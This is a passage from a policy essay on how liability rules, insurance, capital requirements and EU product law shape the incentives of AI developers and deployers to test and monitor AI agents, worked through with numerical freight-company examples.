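Small producers accounted for most of the change. Among the smallest 80% of firms, abandoned wells fell by 76%, while the largest fifth of firms were no more likely than before to leave the market. The firms that left tended to have poor environmental records, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. Much of the improvement therefore came from careless firms leaving, as in Shavell's model of a capital requirement, rather than from every firm taking more care.

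The fall in abandoned wells is the most convincing result, because the bonds were about the right size to affect it. A producer with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, and plugging a well cost thousands of dollars. A blowout can cost tens of millions, so a $25,000 bond can hardly have given a firm much more reason to prevent one. The exit of the worst firms may explain part of the fall in blowouts, but the figures are statewide totals, and Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual producers.

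Some of the firms that left may have been worth keeping. Supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rule argued that many small producers couldn't find bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

The bonds haven't solved the problem permanently, either. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells in Texas has reached a record $202 million. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that producers often sell low-revenue wells to firms that themselves earn little, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a sale. A capital rule for AI entities should therefore apply again whenever ownership of an agent changes.

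### Cars

Compulsory car insurance appears to have made drivers less careful. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states introduced compulsory insurance, and found that wider insurance led to more road deaths. *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates after states raised the minimum cover, although this is only a correlation.

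Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which people claim mainly from their own insurers and have less scope to sue the driver who hit them. These laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. (NBER's summary of the research, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase at about 10%.) A no-fault law is a fair parallel for an AI entity that takes over part of a human's liability, because in both cases the victim has another source of money and the careless party faces less liability. Deaths rose even though careless drivers also risk their own lives, a danger that an AI developer who skips a test does not face.

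The tank, well and car studies are consistent if we consider what the insurer could observe. Insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction, and a driller has a public record of violations. A car insurer of that period knew a driver's age and past accidents but not whether he was watching the road.

The starting points also differed. Tank owners moved from a state fund that didn't price risk to insurers that did. Texas drillers had been able to abandon their wells, but now needed an insurer willing to back them. Many of the drivers already had assets, a licence and a clean record to protect, and insurance covered some of their potential losses.

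An insurer can check which model an AI agent runs on, what the agent has permission to do and whether a person must approve a payment. It will have a much harder time judging whether the developer's safety tests were good enough to find a dangerous fault, or whether the person who approves payments reads them first.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

American insurers have so far done more to exclude AI than to price it. Most business policies were written before generative AI became widespread and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they never considered. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and several partners estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from this unpriced coverage, which insurers call silent cover. A silent policy is an extreme case of the flat premium, because its price doesn't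 depend on whether the customer uses AI at all.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, and standard wording for excluding generative AI became available in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed to use AI exclusions during the year, and the news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's version excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used. In July Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the industry's standard forms, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

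A filing doesn't mean that an insurer will use the exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. Exclusions could make some firms more careful, since a business that loses its cover has its own assets at risk again. But if a firm has few assets, exclusions would only leave victims with less to collect.

A small market for dedicated AI insurance is growing alongside the exclusions.

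| Insurer | What it offers | What it checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Up to $50 million per customer | Certification against its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter |
| Armilla AI | Up to $25 million for errors, poor performance and regulatory violations | |
| Munich Re | Payment when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level | Its own evaluation of the system |
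| AXA XL | An addition to cyber policies for firms that develop or deploy their own generative models | Excludes users of other companies' services, such as ChatGPT |
| Beazley | | Answers to structured questions about how the customer governs its AI |

AIUC's arrangement comes closest to Shavell's case of an insurer that can observe care, because a customer that fails the evaluations can lose its cover. AXA XL's exclusion affects the typical deployer, which runs an agent on somebody else's model and can't show an insurer how the developer built that model.

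The largest developers can't buy enough insurance to cover their risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself. A captive keeps the company's own money at stake, so it preserves the incentive to take care, but victims can collect no more than they already could from a solvent developer.

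Insurers have two main difficulties with AI. Losses vary enormously, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London market found that insurers often couldn't tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business, and collected little information about this before selling a policy.

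### Whether insurers will make AI safer

The record of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurance and capital requirements will restore care. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that more than twenty years of cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, from which they might learn whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business to a rival. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry and gave little or no discount for better security.

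The insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. Lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the record might help a plaintiff. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that AI insurers will likewise help customers limit their legal exposure without making AI systems much safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data.

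Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue the opposite in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They compare AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin helped introduce in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more recent example, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard.

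Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers demand such controls, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much this achieves. Insurers seem good at spreading cheap precautions that everyone already knows are useful. They have a poor record of discovering which precautions work, and AI developers don't yet agree on what adequate testing involves. Insurance is therefore more likely to get deployers to add approval steps and spending limits than to get developers to find better tests.

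The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market should develop, as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right, but cyber insurance became a large business without improving security much, so a thriving AI insurance market wouldn't show that insurance was making anyone more careful.

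Better information would help. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents so that insurers can estimate how often things go wrong. It also recommends licensing organisations to verify AI systems independently. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification idea, sponsored the CSIS study. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations from July 2027, and courts will give their findings some weight as evidence.

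A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that the developer or deployer of a verified system isn't liable for harms in the verified category. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of lying to the verifier or hiding material risks from it. Verification could then backfire, because an honest but careless developer would have little liability left to insure, and further testing would hardly lower its premium.

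### Losses too large to insure

An error in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurers rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, and that fails if all the claims arrive together. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for AI companies to be required to carry insurance, as nuclear power companies are.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American nuclear regime after private insurers refused to cover reactors on their own. Under the current rules, each operator must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays into a shared pool, up to a maximum for each reactor. The law caps liability at the total of the insurance and the pool, and Congress would decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond that. AIUC and its partners have sketched an AI version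 with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions.

The effect on care depends on who bears which part of the loss. Suppose 20 developers each have $500 million of cover and must pay up to $1 billion into the pool. One of them has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution would halve that chance, which is worth $500 million a year to society. Assume its insurer would notice the precaution and lower the premium to match.

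| Who bears the loss | Amount | What the precaution saves them each year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that causes the disaster | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| The other 19 developers | $19 billion | $95 million |
| Victims or taxpayers | $79.5 billion | $397.5 million |

The developer would spend at most $7.5 million on a precaution worth $500 million. If it had $50 billion in assets and no cap, the same precaution would save it about $250 million, so the regime would remove 97% of its incentive. The cap doesn't protect a startup worth $100 million, because the startup could never have paid the capped amount, and compulsory insurance gives it more reason to take care. The nuclear model would therefore make small developers more careful and large ones, which usually train the most powerful models, less careful.

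The pool partly makes up for this by giving the other developers a reason to watch the careless one. Its precaution would save them $95 million a year together, so they could afford to inspect it or even pay for the precaution themselves. But AI companies guard their methods from one another, and a developer might rather accept a small chance of paying $1 billion than let a rival's engineers examine its unreleased models.

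Nuclear operators also need a federal licence and answer to a regulator that can shut them down, so their care never depended on liability alone. CSIS adds that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places, while an AI model may run inside the systems of thousands of unrelated businesses. A government would have to define in advance which AI failures counted as one disaster. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

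Weil would use punitive damages for near misses to deal with risks that nobody can insure. A nuclear-style pool could also give developers more reason to take care if it didn't charge them all equally. If the developer at fault had to pay the first $10 billion of the $20 billion pool, the precaution would save that developer about $52 million a year instead of $7.5 million, and victims would receive the same amount.

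## How the rules work along an AI supply chain

How careful a firm is depends partly on what it expects the other firms in the chain to do. A developer that expects its customers to watch an agent closely has less reason to test it. A duty on one firm can therefore make another careless, even when only two firms are involved. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations linked to the AI industry. They note that responsibility becomes fragmented when many firms build a system together.

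### When one precaution replaces another

In the freight example so far, the harm that the developer's testing prevents has not depended on the deployer's monitoring, and vice versa. Suppose instead that testing and monitoring catch many of the same faults.

| Care taken | Yearly chance of a $10 million loss | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
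| Testing only | 6% | $180,000 | $600,000 | $780,000 |
| Monitoring only | 7% | $130,000 | $700,000 | $830,000 |
| Both | 5% | $310,000 | $500,000 | $810,000 |

Testing alone is cheapest for society. Once the developer has tested, monitoring prevents only another $100,000 of expected harm and costs $130,000.

Suppose the two firms are strictly liable for half the loss each, and the developer acts first. If the developer tests, monitoring would reduce the deployer's expected damages by only $50,000, which is less than monitoring costs, so the deployer doesn't monitor. The developer spends $180,000 on testing and expects to pay $300,000 in damages, a total of $480,000. If the developer doesn't test and the deployer knows this, monitoring reduces the deployer's expected damages by $150,000, so the deployer monitors. The developer then expects to pay only $350,000, so it skips testing, and the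 total cost to society is $830,000 instead of $780,000.

If nobody else could take care, half the liability would be enough to make the developer test, because testing would save it $200,000. But the developer skips testing because it can rely on the deployer to monitor. To get the developer to test, the law has to raise its share to about 57%, at which point the deployer would no longer step in. Making the developer liable for the whole loss also works, because testing then saves it $400,000. The deployer owes nothing in that case and rightly doesn't monitor.

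Making the deployer liable for everything can work too, but only if the deployer can tell a tested agent from an untested one. An untested agent would cost it $830,000 a year in monitoring and damages, and a tested one would cost $600,000. The deployer would therefore pay up to $230,000 extra for a tested agent, which is more than testing costs. If it can't tell them apart, it won't pay extra, and the developer has no reason to test.

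A negligence rule gives the right result if courts judge each precaution in light of the other. But a court that looked at monitoring alone would see that it prevents $300,000 of harm for $130,000, and would find any deployer that skipped it negligent. Both firms would then take care, at a total cost of $810,000.

### When users can't see how accurate an AI system is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a user who can't see what the developer has done to reduce hallucinations. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may hurt somebody else. An AI system advises her. It either has sound information and is right, or hallucinates and gives advice that is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. If she causes harm, her reputation suffers. The developer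 can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert knows only how accurate the technology was before that spending. The model assumes that there is one developer and that both the developer and the expert can pay any damages.

If the expert is liable, she checks the advice and acts on it exactly as society would want, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because it can't charge for an improvement nobody sees. If the developer is liable, it improves the system, though by less than would be best, and the expert no longer checks and acts as society would want.

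One of the paper's numerical examples shows how much the expert's use of an AI system can depend on who is liable. The risky option earns her 4 units but has a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm to somebody else, which would also cost her 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. By the paper's formulas, a liable expert ignores the system if it is right less than about 57% of the time, checks its go-ahead if it is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and follows it unchecked above 95%. If the developer is liable instead, the expert acts on any go-ahead without checking, however inaccurate the system is.

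Making the expert liable can therefore be the better rule only when checking is worthwhile and the technology is moderately accurate. Once the technology is good enough, making the developer liable is always better, because no other rule gives the developer a reason to improve the system further. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. Their model concerns advice, which a person can check before acting. An agent that deletes a warehouse's records in seconds leaves little time for checking, and in the model, ineffective checking favours making the developer liable.

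Better human checking can also make the AI system less accurate, because the developer relies on the checker, as it relied on the deployer's monitoring in the freight example. Developer liability sometimes reduces the use of AI. An expert who worries about her reputation may decide not to use the system because she knows she won't check its output if the developer is liable.

A compromise would make the expert liable unless she had checked the AI's output. This weakens the case for always making her liable, but it leads to too much checking, because a check moves the liability to the developer. If she cares little about her reputation and a court can't find out what the check revealed, she may discover a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer to pay.

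### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A duty on the firm further down the chain can even make the product less safe than no duty would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that chooses how safe to make a general-purpose model and an application builder that can make it safer. The two firms share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

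In the simplest version, the revenue equals the product's safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875. The regulator then requires the application builder's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can add nothing and leave the builder to reach 0.49 alone, which the builder will do because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the builder's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

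Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this type, some weak standard for the builder alone will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. Standards for both firms can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the builder must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms already wanted to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to do the same.

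Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, but the warehouse isn't a customer of either firm. However, the revenue in the model can be read as damages that the firms avoid. The model then describes two firms that share strict liability, and a weak legal duty on the deployer alone could backfire in the same way.

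### Robots and self-driving cars

Under Guerra, Parisi and Pi's rule for robots, the manufacturer pays for an accident only when nobody was careless. This gives the manufacturer a reason to invest in research on safer robots. The manufacturer also includes the expected cost of these accidents in each robot's price, which makes unsafe robots expensive and discourages people from using any robot too much.

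Under this rule, the outcome in the freight example depends on what courts require of the deployer.

| Deployer's legal duty | Developer's yearly cost if it tests | Developer's yearly cost if it doesn't | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to monitor | $780,000 | $1,000,000 | Testing only | $780,000 |
| Always monitor | $680,000 | $700,000 | Both | $810,000 |
| Monitor only untested agents | $780,000 | $700,000 | Monitoring only | $830,000 |

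The third duty has the worst result, though it seems the most sensible because monitoring an untested agent is worth its cost. The developer saves the cost of testing, and the deployer has to spend $130,000 on monitoring. A court that judges each deployer on the facts of its case could easily impose this duty without noticing its effect on developers.

If the deployer knew in advance that the agent was untested, it would pay $130,000 less for it, and the developer would be better off testing. Shavell's proposal that owners of self-driving cars pay damages to the state also relies on buyers knowing which cars are safer and paying more for them. That assumption is more reasonable for cars, which crash in public, than for an AI agent whose underlying model may change every few months.

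### Europe's new product rules

The EU is about to make AI developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, even if customers use the software through the cloud. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public has a right to expect, but not that anyone was careless.

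Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months to go, and another twelve had prepared drafts.

| Party | Liable for a defective AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Application builder that sells the finished agent | Yes, including for defects in the model it built in |
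| Developer of the model | Yes, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. It has a defence if the builder's design or instructions were to blame |
| Firm that sells somebody else's agent under its own name | Yes, as a manufacturer |
| Firm that substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it or puts it into service | Yes, as a manufacturer, unless the defect was in a part it didn't change |
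| Importer | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Business that only uses the agent | Not under the directive, though national law may make it liable |

Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two tests. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A freight company would probably become a manufacturer if it retrained a booking agent to drive forklifts, but it wouldn't if it only changed the agent's greeting.

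If several firms are liable, they are jointly and severally liable. No firm can reduce what it owes the victim because of a contract or because a third party contributed to the harm. National law governs contribution claims between the firms, but a small software supplier's customers can agree by contract to give up their claims against it.

These rules protect victims well, but they leave the final division of the loss between the firms to national law and contracts. In the freight example, whether the developer tests depends on that division.

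The directive also leaves out many losses that AI agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, so the warehouse whose records an agent deleted would get nothing. Individuals can't claim for professional data, property they use exclusively for work, or purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear losses from its AI agent, and notes that the directive doesn't cover lost money.

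It may not cover accidents in testing either. A manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If experimental agents like OpenAI's broke into a European company, their developer could use that defence and could also argue that the victim is a company.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps. According to De Chiara and colleagues, it would have introduced a presumption of fault for operators of AI systems, covering a broad range of damage. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules. One Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps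 with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left group, and found that recent incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate, including over harm during testing.

### Suppliers and juries in the United States

American courts have an older rule for firms that supply parts and raw materials. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the design of the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A company that sells a sound valve is not liable just because someone else uses it in a dangerous boiler.

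*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies this doctrine to AI. It recommends that courts consider each firm's expertise, how much each firm contributed to the harm, and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. It also recommends that courts consider where the system was used and whether the supplier should have foreseen that use.

It's hard to say when a general-purpose model is a sound part, because a model that readily deletes records may suit an accountant but be dangerous for a freight company. The doctrine could also discourage developers from helping their customers. A developer that sends engineers to help design the freight company's agent risks becoming liable for the design, even though those engineers may know better than anyone how to make the agent safe.

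Juries often decide the exact split. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 reached down for a dropped phone, and the car crashed and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had said it would appeal, and an appeal court could still change the verdict.

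A manufacturer that always expected to pay 33% of the loss would take a precaution only if it cost less than 33% of the harm it prevented. But punitive damages brought Tesla's bill to about $243 million, almost twice the whole loss, so a jury's percentages can be a poor guide to what a manufacturer has at stake. Punitive damages are also the hardest part of the bill to predict, so it's unclear how much they add to the incentive to test the next product.

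### Indemnities, hidden models and missing logs

A contract can undo a liability rule that would otherwise work. Suppose the law makes the freight developer liable for the whole loss, but its terms of service require the deployer to reimburse the developer for whatever it pays victims. If the deployer is rich and can't tell whether the agent was tested, the developer skips testing and the deployer monitors, at a total cost of $830,000. If the deployer has only $1 million, it can't reimburse much and has too little at stake to monitor. The developer still bears most of the loss, so it tests the agent. An indemnity from a rich deployer can therefore reduce the developer's care more than one from a poor deployer.

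Developers sometimes make the promise themselves. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise may also commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. In the freight example, a developer that agreed to cover the deployer's damages would bear the whole loss, so it would test. But some developers disclaim responsibility for errors and tell users to verify the AI's output.

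Deployers could pay more for better-tested models if they could see the testing. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that firms building on a general-purpose model depend on its developer for assurances about its behavior and information about its limits.

EU legislators adopted an amendment to the AI Act in June 2026 that deals with part of this problem. If a customer adapts an AI system for a use that the Act classes as high-risk, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the customer access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. The obligations for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

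Secrecy doesn't always lead to less testing. When the firms share liability equally, the developer can rely on the deployer to monitor the agent only if the deployer knows that it is untested. Otherwise, the deployer may trust the developer and not monitor, and that risk gives the developer a reason to test. But each firm could also wrongly assume that the other is taking care, and then neither would.

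After an accident, a court may need records to work out who was careless. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and deployers to store them for at least six months (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). Under the product liability directive, a victim has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The deployer may have lawfully deleted the logs before the victim sues.

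The directive requires a court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the logs no longer exist, the court can still presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The firms get no such help in dividing the damages among themselves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains in which firms often document little about whom they depend on, and outputs are difficult to trace to a single source. A court that can't tell who was careless might split the loss equally, and under that rule the freight developer skips testing.

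### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 in 2026. The developer of such a model may not know which firms deploy it and may have no contract with them, in which case those firms cannot use a price or an indemnity to reward the developer for testing.

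Suppose a developer could remove a fault for $2 million before publishing a model that 500 firms will use. The fix would save each firm $10,000 in expected damages, or $5 million in all. No single firm would pay for it, and the 500 firms may never find one another to split the cost. If the developer owes nothing to anyone, it has no financial reason to remove the fault.

The EU's product liability directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, if a company builds such software into a product it sells, a court can hold the company liable for the software's defects, but not the people who wrote it. This gives the company a reason to test the model, and having the weights makes that easier. But if 500 companies use the same model, each may pay to look for the same fault. A developer that publishes a model as part of its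 business isn't exempt, and courts will probably have to decide when a free model that attracts customers to paid services counts as part of the developer's business.

Teichmann attributes the AI Act's lighter duties for open models to the developer's loss of control after release. That is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for what others later do to the model, but a weaker reason to excuse faults that were there before it published the weights, when it had full control. Strict liability for those faults would make the developer fix them or stop publishing, and stopping would be a real loss if many people could have used the model for free.

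### Adding an AI entity to the chain

An AI entity changes what the developer and deployer each expect to pay, and therefore what each expects the other to do. To show both firms' incentives, suppose the deployer alone can also limit the agent's permissions. This costs $20,000 a year and lowers the chance of the $10 million loss by one percentage point, whatever else the firms do. The best outcome is then for the developer to test and the deployer to limit permissions but not monitor, at a total cost of $700,000.

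| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays 40%, and outsiders fund the entity's 20% | Doesn't test | Limits permissions | $920,000 |
| Each firm pays 40%, and the deployer funds the entity's 20% | Doesn't test | Limits permissions and monitors | $750,000 |
| Each firm pays 40%, and the developer funds the entity's 20% | Tests | Limits permissions | $700,000 |
| The developer pays 50%, the deployer 30%, and outsiders fund the entity's 20% | Tests | Limits permissions | $700,000 |
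| The developer pays everything, and the entity pays only what the developer can't | Tests | Does nothing | $780,000 |
| As in the previous row, but a deployer that carelessly fails to limit permissions pays instead | Tests | Limits permissions | $700,000 |

Under the fourth rule, outside money surprisingly gives a better result than a 50/50 split between the firms. The entity's whole share comes out of the deployer's, which leaves the deployer with too little at stake to monitor, so the developer can't rely on the deployer's monitoring. The improvement depends on testing being the better precaution. If monitoring were better, the same rule would give the wrong result, and legislators will rarely know which is better for a whole industry.

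The last rule requires less of that knowledge. It resembles Guerra, Parisi and Pi's rule, with the AI entity paying if the developer can't. Courts would still have to identify the precautions that only the deployer can take, and avoid requiring the deployer to make up for tests the developer didn't run. Under the fifth rule, the developer could get the same result by selling only to customers who agree to limited permissions, if it could check that they complied.

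Joint and several liability wouldn't prevent the bad result in the first row if the entity's fund were large enough. To keep the developer careful, the law would have to stop the developer from recovering money that outsiders had put into the fund.

An application builder has the same incentives as the developer for the parts of the agent it designs, so it too should have no claim on outsiders' money. But if the developer of a free, open model already owes nothing, it has no incentive from liability for an AI entity to weaken. Only direct liability for faults in the model it released would create one.

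In Europe, an AI entity could also give the developer a new defence. Any legal person that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer, and an AI entity whose agent rewrote its own software might qualify. The original developer could then argue that the defect arose after it had lost control of the product. The directive's preamble weakens that argument by stating that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But a preamble only guides courts in interpreting the law, so a legislature that created AI entities would need to put the same principle into the statute.
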